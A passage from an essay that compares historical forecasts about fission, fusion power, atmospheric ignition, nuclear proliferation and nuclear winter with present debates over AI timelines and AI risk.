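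A footnote in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* answers a weaker defence of Fermi, that he could have doubted a chain reaction because the Earth had not already blown up. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not, which is a good answer. They also conclude from Fermi's error that people can always find plausible arguments against true things. But people can find plausible arguments for false things just as easily, as with hafnium, so knowing the outcome does not show which arguments were good at the time.

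Whether 10% was too low depends on what Fermi was estimating. If he meant only the chance that some neutrons come out, it looks too low, because the fragments' surplus of neutrons was a strong reason to expect this. Szilard saw this as soon as he heard about fission. If Fermi meant the chance of a bomb in time for the coming war, 10% was reasonable. As an illustration, someone who gave a 70% chance that neutrons come out, a 50% chance that some obtainable material releases enough of them, and a 30% chance that a bomb could be ready in time would have arrived at about 10%. Two physicists could therefore agree about the physics and still give very different probabilities because they were estimating different things.

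Fermi's doubts did not delay the test. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and, with Walter Zinn, detected the neutrons in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939. Fermi had already set up his own experiment, and it produced the same result.

Fermi and Szilard disagreed about secrecy. Szilard later said that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi agreed to wait when Szilard and Teller outvoted him, but he insisted on publishing once Joliot-Curie had done so, and the Columbia papers appeared in April. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fermi lost the argument over publishing, but that describes only the earlier vote. Given a 10% chance of a chain reaction, Rabi and Szilard had the better case for secrecy. The physicists would have lost some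 credit by waiting a few months, while publishing helped to start a German programme.

### Possible, but when, and with what harm?

By the spring of 1939 physicists had good evidence that a chain reaction was possible, but little idea how long a bomb would take. Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists that year generally thought the next generation would build a bomb, if anyone did. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, said it could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". At its peak, however, the Manhattan Project used 0.2% of the American workforce.

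The estimates below, most of them collected by Ord, were wrong in both directions.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Francis Perrin: a critical mass of 44 tons of uranium, or 13 with a layer to reflect neutrons | The Hiroshima bomb held 64 kg of enriched uranium |
| February 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls: a pound or two of pure uranium-235 | As above |
| July 1941 | British government committee: $20 million for a plant making ten uranium bombs a year | The American plants cost over 40 times as much |
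| Late 1942 | Vannevar Bush, head of American war research: $400 million, with bombs from about the start of 1945 | About $2 billion; first test in July 1945 |

Frisch and Peierls's estimate was far too low, but it persuaded the British government to take a bomb seriously. They were right on the central point, that a bomb using fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 would need kilograms of it, not tons. Bush's date was good partly by coincidence, because according to Wellerstein the project did not go as Bush had planned. Still, forecasts of the date became much better once people had measured the neutrons and a government was willing to pay for whatever the work required. In 1933 Szilard had neither the measurements nor the funding, and could not have given a useful date.

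The harm was even harder to foresee. In 1939 Szilard mainly feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one and surrendered two months before the first American test. The United States dropped its bombs on Japan, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people. MIRI counts the prediction that such bombs could play a critical role in the conflict with Germany as a success, which is true only in the sense that fear of a German bomb drove the American project.

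Physicists could estimate the size of a nuclear explosion from the energy in a kilogram of uranium, but they could not work out which country would have the bomb first or whether that country would use it. Szilard, Bohr and Bush did predict during the war that one country's bomb would drive others to build their own, and Wellerstein calls them truly visionary for this. They reached this prediction by thinking about how governments behave.

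## Fusion power: known physics and a date that kept moving

Physicists built a working reactor within four years of discovering fission. They achieved fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in the laboratory in the 1930s and in a bomb in 1952, but no fusion plant has ever supplied electricity to a customer. An old joke says that fusion is always thirty years away, because researchers, officials and company founders have been predicting dates for such a plant since the 1950s and have missed so many of them.

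The other three precedents concern dangers, but fusion is a delayed benefit, so the two sides swap roles. People who warn about AI risk expect AI to become powerful soon, so they have to explain why engineers were too optimistic about fusion. Skeptics, who argue that technology arrived in time to feed India, cite fusion as a technology that has not arrived.

### What a fusion reactor has to do

Nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, so the fuel must be extremely hot. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mix of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Above 100 million degrees this fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei. The plasma must also be dense enough for nuclei to meet often, and it must hold its heat long enough for fusion to replace what leaks away.

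Multiplying the density n, the temperature T and the confinement time τ gives the triple product. The confinement time measures how quickly the plasma would cool if nothing reheated it. Only a fifth of the energy from each reaction stays in the plasma, because neutrons carry off the rest. The plasma ignites, meaning that it keeps itself hot, when this fifth equals the heat it loses:

n² × S × E / 20 = 3 × n × T / τ

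Here E is the energy that each reaction releases, S measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature, and T is in units of energy. Rearranging gives the triple product needed for ignition:

n × T × τ = 60 × T² / (S × E)

The right-hand side is lowest at about 160 million degrees. A magnetic machine typically holds 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre, far fewer than air does. At that density, the plasma has to hold its heat for about two seconds. Laser fusion instead squeezes the fuel until it is much denser than lead, for less than a billionth of a second.

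The scientific gain, Q, is the fusion power divided by the heating power that reaches the fuel. A machine with gain Q needs Q/(Q + 5) of the triple product required for ignition, so breaking even (Q = 1) takes only a sixth of it. Producing net electricity is much harder. Suppose a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and 40% of the electricity its heating system uses reaches the plasma. Each megawatt of heating then requires 2.5 megawatts of electricity.

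| Q | Share of the triple product for ignition | Electricity made per megawatt of heating | Electricity left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11% | 0.6 MW | −1.9 MW |
| 1 | 17% | 0.8 MW | −1.7 MW |
| 5 | 50% | 2.4 MW | −0.1 MW |
| 10 | 67% | 4.4 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 30 | 86% | 12.4 MW | 9.9 MW |

A real plant also has to power its magnets and pumps. In *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history written for the US Congress, Rowberg (2000) says an operating reactor needs a Q above 10. The best tokamaks, doughnut-shaped chambers that hold the plasma with magnets, had by then reached about 0.6.

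A fusion plant that produced more electricity than it used could still fail as a business, because it would have to run reliably for decades and sell power as cheaply as its rivals. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) calls the physics criterion behind the triple product only one of many equally important factors in a design's commercial viability.

In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California, became the first machine to pass Q = 1, when its beams delivered about 2 megajoules to a fuel pellet that released about 3. But the lasers draw roughly 100 times as much energy from the grid as they deliver (Becker 2025, *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI*), so the pellet released less than 2% of the energy the shot used. NIF had repeated the result seven times by August 2025 (ASME, *Fusion Time*), whereas a power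 plant of this kind would have to fire about once a second.

### Seventy years of dates

In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably produced fusion, but withdrew the claim a few months later. ZETA was a pinch machine, which squeezes plasma by running a current through it. According to Hackaday (2021), the failure of pinch designs ended a 1950s assumption that fusion was only a few years away. Later forecasters usually predicted a longer wait.

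| Made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, an Indian physicist: control over fusion energy within 20 years | No scientific gain by 1975 |
| 1967 | US Atomic Energy Commission: scientific feasibility in 10 to 11 years | First scientific gain in 2022 |
| 1971 | The same agency: scientific feasibility by 1980, with enough money | As above |
| Early 1970s | The same agency: a demonstration power reactor in the mid-1990s | Nobody has built one |
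| 1980 | US Congress: an engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration reactor by 2000 | Congress did not provide the money |
| 1990 | US advisory committee: commercial fusion by 2025 | No commercial plant |
| 2006 | ITER, an international tokamak in France: first plasma in 2016 | Now expected around 2034 |
| 2009 | NIF: ignition by 2012 | December 2022 |
| 2021 | Helion, an American company: net electricity by 2024 | Missed |

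About half of these forecasts concern electricity or power plants, but forecasters missed scientific gain, an easier target, just as often. The 1971 date was 42 years early, and the machine that eventually succeeded was a laser built for weapons research. Readers also often confuse these stages. In *Forecasting fusion power*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter explains that an expert's estimate of 10 to 15 years referred to research reactors with a Q above 5, and that commercial power might take 30 years.

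Officials were more accurate when they gave the earliest possible date for a demonstration reactor, and two such forecasts proved true. According to Rowberg, officials told Congress in 1974 that a demonstration reactor was impossible before the late 1990s, and in 1976 that it would not be ready before 2005 to 2010.

The predicted dates for fusion power slipped even while the machines were improving exponentially. Rowberg reports that the fusion power produced in tokamaks rose nearly a trillionfold in about thirty years, doubling every nine months. The growth then stopped. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts from 24 megawatts of heating, and no tokamak has beaten that peak since. Producing more power required a much larger machine, and ITER, the one governments chose to build, is still under construction. A forecaster in 1995 could have measured the trend accurately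 and still not have known when a power station would open.

In *Fusion power's future* (2022), Peter Turchi, who has worked in plasma physics for 60 years, gives a more precise version of the joke. When the research was ten years old, he writes, the reactor was said to be ten years away, and after thirty years it was said to be thirty years away. We would expect this if forecasters knew little about the remaining problems except how long people had been working on them.

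Takeda (2023) checked the joke that fusion is always years away against published forecasts and found that pessimism peaked in the 2000s, when commercial power seemed as much as 53 years away. In Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away*, Takeda says that scientists put fusion 28.3 years away two decades ago and 17.8 years away now. The expected wait has shrunk by only about ten years in that time, so the expected date is now about ten years later. Takeda, who is chief strategist at a fusion start-up, calls this progress.

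Skeptics think fusion insiders who need money promise a date soon enough to attract it, and they suspect AI companies of doing the same. Helion fits this pattern. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company's bold claims helped it raise $1.5 billion. The US government's fusion programme fits less well, because in 1984 the Department of Energy said practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away, and such a distant date seems unlikely to help win a larger budget.

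### A date for every budget

The proponents' main reply is that the forecasts depended on money that never came. Their best evidence is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which set out five possible budgets, called Logics. The plan projected that a demonstration reactor might run in about 1990 if the programme got all the money it could use (Logic V), but that practical fusion power might never come if research continued at a steady low level (Logic I).

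The table compares the three budgets in between with what Congress provided. Amounts are in millions of 1978 dollars, and the actual figures are Rowberg's, adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Actual | Logic II: reactor in the early 21st century | Logic III: reactor in 1998 | Logic IV: reactor in the early to mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 325 | 303 | 410 | 437 |
| 1982 | 322 | 403 | 755 | 949 |
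| 1985 | 273 | 415 | 686 | 1,106 |
| 1990 | 173 | 613 | 746 | 1,329 |
| 1995 | 168 | 600 | 1,041 | Finished |
| Total from 1978 | 4,500 (to 1998) | 16,200 | 15,500 | 14,800 |

American spending kept up with Logic II for two years and then stayed below it. By 1998 the country had spent 29% of the $15.5 billion that Logic III required. At the same average rate, it would have spent the full amount in about 2050. So it is unfair to quote the 1976 plan as a failed promise of fusion by 1998.

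The cuts had little to do with laboratory results. Paz-Soldan writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that budgets roughly followed the price of oil and that funding was "sub-critical" for much of the time. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, similarly finds that outside events caused the major rises and falls in funding, and that scientific success never produced a large, lasting increase. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) cited changed energy and economic circumstances when it revised the priorities of a programme that had aimed for a working reactor by 2000. Stephen Dean writes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that the United States built no major new fusion machine after the one it started in the 1970s. Dean chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan, so he has an interest in defending it.

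### Would the money have been enough?

The spending record shows that nobody tested the 1976 forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast was right. The planners were unsure about the physics. Under Logic III, they expected the reactor in 1995 if early results were good and in 2005 if those results were poor. They also warned that the date depended substantially on how optimistic one was, and they warned against following the plan blindly.

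Some projects got their money and still ran late or fell short. Congress paid for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor and expected it to break even, but its Q peaked at about 0.3 in 1994. ITER has cost its members many billions of dollars. In 2006 its first plasma was expected in ten years, and in 2024, after trouble with faulty components, its managers set a new start date that was again ten years away. They do not plan to use deuterium and tritium until 2039. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that fusion machines have always taken 10 to 15 years from starting up to performing near their best.

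The United States also accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, and by 2000 the European and Japanese programmes were considerably larger than its own. None of these programmes has built a demonstration reactor. According to a skeptical note from Harvard's Belfer Center, the best results still fell short of a practical power source after nearly seventy years of research worldwide.

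The funding defence is strongest on engineering. A power plant would need a blanket, a layer around the plasma that absorbs neutrons and turns their energy into usable heat. Becker reports that nobody has built a full-scale one. Neutrons also damage the reactor's walls. Before trusting a design, engineers would need to expose materials to neutrons continuously for years, and no facility exists where they can do that. The 1976 plan included a $500 million test reactor for this sort of work, to open in 1988. With that money, engineers would probably have learned decades ago which materials survive, although the results might have been discouraging.

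More funding would have done less to lower the cost of fusion power. The money might have gone to the wrong design. An advisory board, ERAB (1986), warned that focusing on the conventional tokamak too early could delay an attractive commercial reactor. Fusion would also have to compete with gas and solar power, whose prices a fusion research budget doesn't control. A fusion plant would be at least as complicated as a fission plant, and American utilities stopped ordering fission plants at the end of the 1970s, even though the technology worked, largely because the plants cost too much and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

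Slow progress and small budgets also reinforced each other. Rowberg thinks Congress began to cut funding partly because it realized a commercial plant was several decades away. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that by 1995 a presidential panel doubted the programme would ever receive its planned budgets of up to $860 million a year. In 2000 the programme received $250 million. More money would very likely have produced a demonstration reactor sooner, perhaps by decades, but there is little reason to think the reactor would have sold electricity at a competitive price by 1998.

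### Where fusion stands in late 2026

Private investors have now supplied some of the missing money. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is building SPARC, a tokamak that is much smaller than ITER but has stronger magnets. In 2021 the company aimed to show scientific gain by 2025. In May 2025 its leaders expected to finish the machine in 2026, but that August it was only "about 80% complete", according to Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*. The $1 billion round followed $863 million raised the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

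In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) predicts that SPARC will be the second machine to achieve scientific gain. This is plausible because SPARC relies on the same physics as ITER. But SPARC has no blanket, will not make electricity, and can run for only about 30 seconds before heat threatens its magnets.

Helion wants to skip the blanket by drawing electricity directly from the expanding plasma. After its Polaris prototype missed the 2024 target, the company changed the goal from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", Neuhauser reports. A machine can meet the new goal while using more electricity than it makes. Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft from 2028, but on its website it now promises only "initial operations" that year, and a Helion executive has ruled out reaching the full 50 megawatts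 by then.

Two plasma physicists published criticisms of Helion's approach this year. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Helion's Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel's nuclei probably cannot stay much hotter than its electrons in a power plant, although Helion assumes they can. The company replies that it recovers energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and does so before the nuclei cool. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Helion publishes less than its competitors. Investors seem undeterred, since Helion's latest funding round reached $500 million in September (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*).

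Pacific Fusion, which plans to crush its fuel with huge pulses of current, recently began building a test facility in New Mexico, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). The company aims for net energy in the early 2030s.

### Is AI another fusion?

Sam Altman's forecasts give skeptics one embarrassing link between fusion and AI. Altman, who runs OpenAI and was chairman of Helion's board, said in 2022 that by 2024 Helion would answer every question needed to design a mass-producible generator. He has also promised a great deal from AI. But his record at Helion is evidence about his own optimism, and AI forecasts have to be checked against results in AI.

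Proponents reply that AI has had the money that fusion lacked and sells usable products along the way. The second difference matters more, because a tokamak with a Q of 0.6 has no electricity to sell, so its builders depend on governments and patient investors throughout development. An AI system that fails at four tasks in ten can still be worth paying for, and the sales help to fund its successor. AI companies also release new models every few months, while a new tokamak takes years to build. Turchi thinks this kind of quick repetition rescued electric rocket engines, which people also used to call thirty years away and which now fly on hundreds of spacecraft.

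This reply has limits, since AI companies still spend heavily because they expect to succeed later, and investors could lose interest as Congress did when oil became cheap. We can infer from sales that current systems are useful, but not how many difficult steps remain before AI could do everything its makers promise, or cause a catastrophe.

An older post on LessWrong argued that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, was at least as far away as commercial fusion. The writer's reasons were that scientists knew the physics of fusion, had a blueprint they trusted and were spending tens of billions of dollars on ITER, while AI researchers had no agreed theory, mostly doubted that existing designs would work at any size, and had spent only tens of millions on their largest projects. One reader objected that a better guide was whether experts tended to be too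 optimistic or too pessimistic about each field. The writer replied that people had been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage in the nineteenth century.

Later events have not supported the comparison. AI companies made existing designs far larger without waiting for a theory, and the results became products people use every day, while ITER fell further behind schedule. The author also gave fusion less than an even chance of "positive energy" by 2035, and NIF passed Q = 1 in 2022, although with lasers instead of a tokamak. It is still unclear which technology will arrive first, partly because people disagree about what would count as general intelligence. But a complete theory and an agreed blueprint were poor predictors of which field would move faster.

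Another reader of the post pointed out that fusion is hard only when it has to be controlled. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb seven years after Hiroshima, because a bomb does not have to hold a plasma steady, withstand the neutrons it produces or make a profit. If AI could do great harm without being reliable or cheap, the long delay in fusion power would be weak evidence of how soon the harm could come. Skeptics can answer that an AI system too unreliable to run a business unsupervised would probably also fail at a long and complicated plan to cause a catastrophe.

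## Nuclear war and proliferation: wrong warnings, or warnings that worked

Many forecasts implied that nuclear war would have happened by now. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading foreign policy theorist, said the world was moving unavoidably towards a strategic nuclear war. The political scientist John Mueller collects such forecasts in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* and concludes: "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated."

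Skeptics about AI risk often cite this record and conclude that the nuclear warnings were wrong. People worried about AI risk reply that governments responded to the warnings with treaties and safeguards, and that the world still came close to disaster several times. Each reading fits some nuclear fears much better than others.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, and that the heat from this fusion could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer went to Michigan to discuss this with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the bomb programme. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe as saying in 1982 that he hadn't believed it "from the first minute".

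Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first bombs. Fusion would heat the air, but the hot electrons in it would radiate energy away, and most of that energy would escape because air is transparent. The reaction could spread only if the heating outpaced the loss, so they calculated

safety factor = energy lost to radiation / energy gained from fusion

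If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. Where the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose the more dangerous value. In one version, for example, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse. The lowest safety factor they found was still about 1.6, at around 116 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun.

The bombs of the time could not have heated enough air to that temperature. The report's summary, much of which appears in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, gives the necessary volume as more than 1,000 cubic metres. Heating that much air enough would take about 30 megatons, over a thousand times the energy of the first bomb, even if all the energy went into the air's nuclei. The physicists thought at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this. In a fireball that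 large, the escaping radiation would also take energy from the electrons it hit, cooling the air further.

The three physicists still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test, when their conclusions depended on longer extrapolations. A 1979 study ruled out igniting the atmosphere or the oceans. It found that the oceans could burn only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium as they do, and even then igniting them would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

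People who retell the story often say that the physicists accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The physicist Adrian Kent traced this figure to a published interview with Compton and, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), found no basis for calculating it in the 1946 report. Bethe told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large".

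Scientists have given false reassurance about nuclear energy too. *Don't Worry*, by the catastrophic-risk researcher Anders Sandberg, discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers uranium would not blow up New York, because French physicists had seen a chain reaction die out in a mass of uranium under water. Engineers then changed the conditions by slowing the neutrons with graphite or using purer uranium-235. Sandberg argues that many assurances about AI make the same mistake, because they are based on how unreliable present systems are. The ignition report was more trustworthy because it covered any temperature a bomb might produce.

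But competent physicists could still miss something. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The designers had used their best guess for lithium, while Teller and his colleagues had deliberately exaggerated the danger, so a similar error was less likely to overturn the conclusion Teller's group reached.

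### Three questions about a disaster that did not happen

The fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere was mistaken, since no treaty or safeguard was what prevented it. It is harder to tell whether warnings of nuclear war were wrong, because people may have prevented the war. A self-defeating forecast, one that prompts people to prevent what it predicts, should pass three tests: the response came before the danger receded, it acted on the cause the forecaster named, and places that didn't respond fared worse. *The Population Bomb* fails the first test, because India was already planting the new high-yield wheat when the book came out.

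The British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists in December 1960 that if the powers failed to agree to stop testing and the arms race sped up, some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. Mueller quotes Snow's word "certainty" but leaves out this condition. Snow argued statistically that if enough countries had enough bombs, some would go off through accident, folly or madness.

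In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, under water and in space. Snow could technically cite the treaty as an excuse for his forecast, but the excuse is weak, because the two superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more than twice as many after the treaty as before it. The world's stock of warheads rose from about 20,000 in 1960 to 38,000 in 1970, yet none went off in war or by accident. The number of countries with bombs, one of the two quantities that worried Snow, rose only from four to six, much less than he expected. Even so, the arms race he feared went ahead, and he was wrong to call the result certain.

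### Kennedy's 15 to 25 nuclear powers

John F. Kennedy gave the best-known forecast of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, in March 1963. Asked at a press conference about talks on a test ban, he said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful" (HistoryCentral, *Press Conference March 21, 1963*, 1963). He then described a possible world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the weapons. The forecast drew on a secret study by his defense secretary, Robert McNamara. Kennedy had made a bolder forecast, with less time to come true, during the 1960 election campaign.

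| Year | Kennedy's forecast of nuclear powers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 (made in 1960) | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 (made in 1963) | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 (made in 1963) | 7 |

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and Pakistan and North Korea were the most recent to acquire them. That count includes Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which tested a device in 1974 but called it peaceful. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

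The 1960 forecast was wrong, and action taken in response to it can't explain why. The only relevant treaty, the partial test ban, was a year old by the 1964 election, too recent to have stopped five or more countries from building bombs.

Kennedy's 1963 forecast is harder to judge because the main response, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, came early enough to affect the number of nuclear-armed countries in 1975. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let international inspectors check their civil nuclear plants. The nuclear powers promise to share civil technology and to negotiate about disarmament.

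The 1968 treaty addressed the fear that a neighbour might be building a bomb in secret, whereas Kennedy had emphasized testing. A government that can see its rivals holding back has less reason to start a programme of its own. In a June 1963 speech, reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), Kennedy said that a test ban would help the nuclear powers deal with the further spread of nuclear arms. But France and China refused to sign the ban he got. Scientific American's *JFK, nuclear weapons and the 1963 Peace Speech* notes that to win support for it at home, he made compromises that encouraged underground testing. A country can also build a simple bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima.

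India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have the bomb. South Africa built its bombs before joining in 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. This pattern looks like strong evidence in the treaty's favour, but it may partly reflect what governments already intended, because those that wanted the bomb had a good reason not to sign.

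South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence that pressure worked, because both took steps towards a bomb and then stopped. In the mid-1970s the United States threatened to cut its military and economic support for South Korea, and South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials made Taiwan stop similar work in the 1970s and again in 1988. Taiwan had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, so the treaty alone had not been enough to stop it.

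Kennedy's figure of 15 would have been right only if eight more countries had acquired a bomb by 1975. South Korea and Taiwan would have added only two, and neither was close by then. Mueller argues that dozens of technologically advanced countries considered the bomb and that most decided against it because it is expensive, difficult to make and likely to provoke other countries. A Times Higher Education review of his book *Atomic Obsession* reports his claim that more countries have given up nuclear weapons than have obtained them. That is true only if the count includes programmes that never produced a bomb. South Africa is the only country to have dismantled bombs it built itself, although Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan handed over Soviet ones.

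So Kennedy's number was probably too high regardless of what anyone did, but the treaty and American pressure probably kept a few countries from building bombs, mostly after 1975. Mueller also blames fear of proliferation for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which came years after Saddam Hussein had shelved his weapons programmes. By Mueller's account, the invasion killed more people than the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

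### Nuclear winter and the Kuwaiti oil fires

In 1983 Carl Sagan, Richard Turco and three colleagues warned that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze crops around the world. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* quotes a warning from the time that human extinction "cannot be excluded". For the climate effect to occur, bombs have to ignite cities, the fires have to produce a great deal of dark soot, and the soot has to rise above the rain clouds. Sunlight helps the smoke rise by warming the soot and the air around it. Once the smoke reaches the stratosphere, 8 to 10 miles up by the researchers' estimate, rain can't wash it out and it can spread around the planet.

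The Gulf War tested part of this theory. In *A Weapon Beyond Control*, published in the Los Angeles Times on 30 January 1991, Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, smoke might cover South Asia and perhaps 20% to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere. He compared the loss of sunlight to that after the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora, which led to "the year without a summer". He wrote that he could not be certain, but thought the smoke was likely enough to threaten the food of hundreds of millions of people that the risk should affect war plans. On television eight days earlier, he had said starvation in South Asia seemed to be "in the cards".

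The Iraqis set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Zimmer (1992) reports that temperatures in Kuwait were at times 20 degrees Fahrenheit below normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record, but the Asian monsoon still came. Most of the smoke rose only about two miles, and none was seen above four. The smoke was half as dark as expected, so sunlight warmed it less, and it mixed with water, so it probably washed out sooner. Firefighters put out the last fire in November, although some early estimates were that this would take three years.

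Other scientists had made more accurate predictions. Richard Small, at a Californian research firm, had predicted that most of the smoke would rise about two miles. British and German teams had expected cooling near the fires and a normal monsoon. According to the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992), Sagan was right to reject King Hussein of Jordan's warning that carbon dioxide from the fires would speed up global warming.

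The fires were a poor test of nuclear winter as a whole because, as Turco told Zimmer, they produced less than 1% as much smoke as a full nuclear war would. But they did show that his team's assumptions about soot and rain needed revising. Later evidence supports the idea that smoke can lift itself. In *Nuclear Winter Update*, Schiff cites satellite measurements of smoke that rose into the stratosphere from Canadian forest fires in 2017.

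Scientists still disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found the most uncertainty in the first step, the fires and their smoke, and the last, how people would respond to failing harvests. Errors also accumulate from one step to the next. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) announced an October lecture at Stanford by Brian Toon, one of the 1983 team. It estimates that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental damage and social collapse could kill ten times as many, but it calls the environmental deaths hard to predict.

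Nuclear winter is a forecast of what would follow a nuclear war, so the absence of a war doesn't count against it. The warning may have made a war less likely. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research had encouraged him to reduce the Soviet arsenal. The world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000. But the Soviet economy was failing and the Cold War was ending, so the stock would probably have fallen a long way even without Sagan's warning.

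### How close the world came

According to a Belfer Center commentary, the superpowers came closest to nuclear war in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president later put the chance of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the risk had been small, but still too large for comfort. The participants could still disagree this much in hindsight because nobody can rerun the crisis.

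Some of the best-known dangerous moments were accidents or errors.

| Date | What went wrong | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | A bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming steps | A simple electrical switch |
| October 1962 | American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo, and its captain reportedly prepared to fire | Another officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, is said to have calmed him |
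| November 1979 | American warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack after someone loaded a training exercise | Radars and satellites showed no missiles |
| September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm |

These incidents differ in how close they came to disaster. In 1979 the system worked roughly as designed, because officers checked one set of instruments against another. The outcome of the submarine incident depended more on who was aboard, although crew members have given conflicting accounts. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted that a real attack would use only five missiles.

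If each of these four incidents had a 10% chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all four without one would be 66%, and together they would have added about 0.5 percentage points to the average annual risk since 1945. With a 1% chance each time, the figures would be 96% and 0.05 percentage points. A list of near misses therefore can't settle the dispute between proponents and skeptics, because they disagree about how likely each incident was to end in an explosion.

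Governments did respond to the danger of accidents. From the early 1960s the United States fitted coded locks to many of its weapons, and in 1963 it and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals. These measures pass the second test better than the partial test ban did, because they directly addressed unauthorized use and misunderstanding. Mueller concedes that a healthy appreciation of the danger led to better strategy and safety. He thinks the larger fear of a planned attack was misplaced, because Soviet leaders had lost so many people in two world wars that they never seriously considered invading Western Europe. That is a good argument against Morgenthau's claim that war was inevitable, but it is less reassuring about false alarms and bomber accidents, which can happen without anyone planning an attack.

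Proponents also can't fully credit both luck and safeguards for the same years without nuclear war, because the more the safeguards reduced the risk, the less luck it took to avoid a war.

### What 81 quiet years can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of nuclear use is the same every year and equal to p, the chance of a run of 81 years without it is

(1 − p)^81

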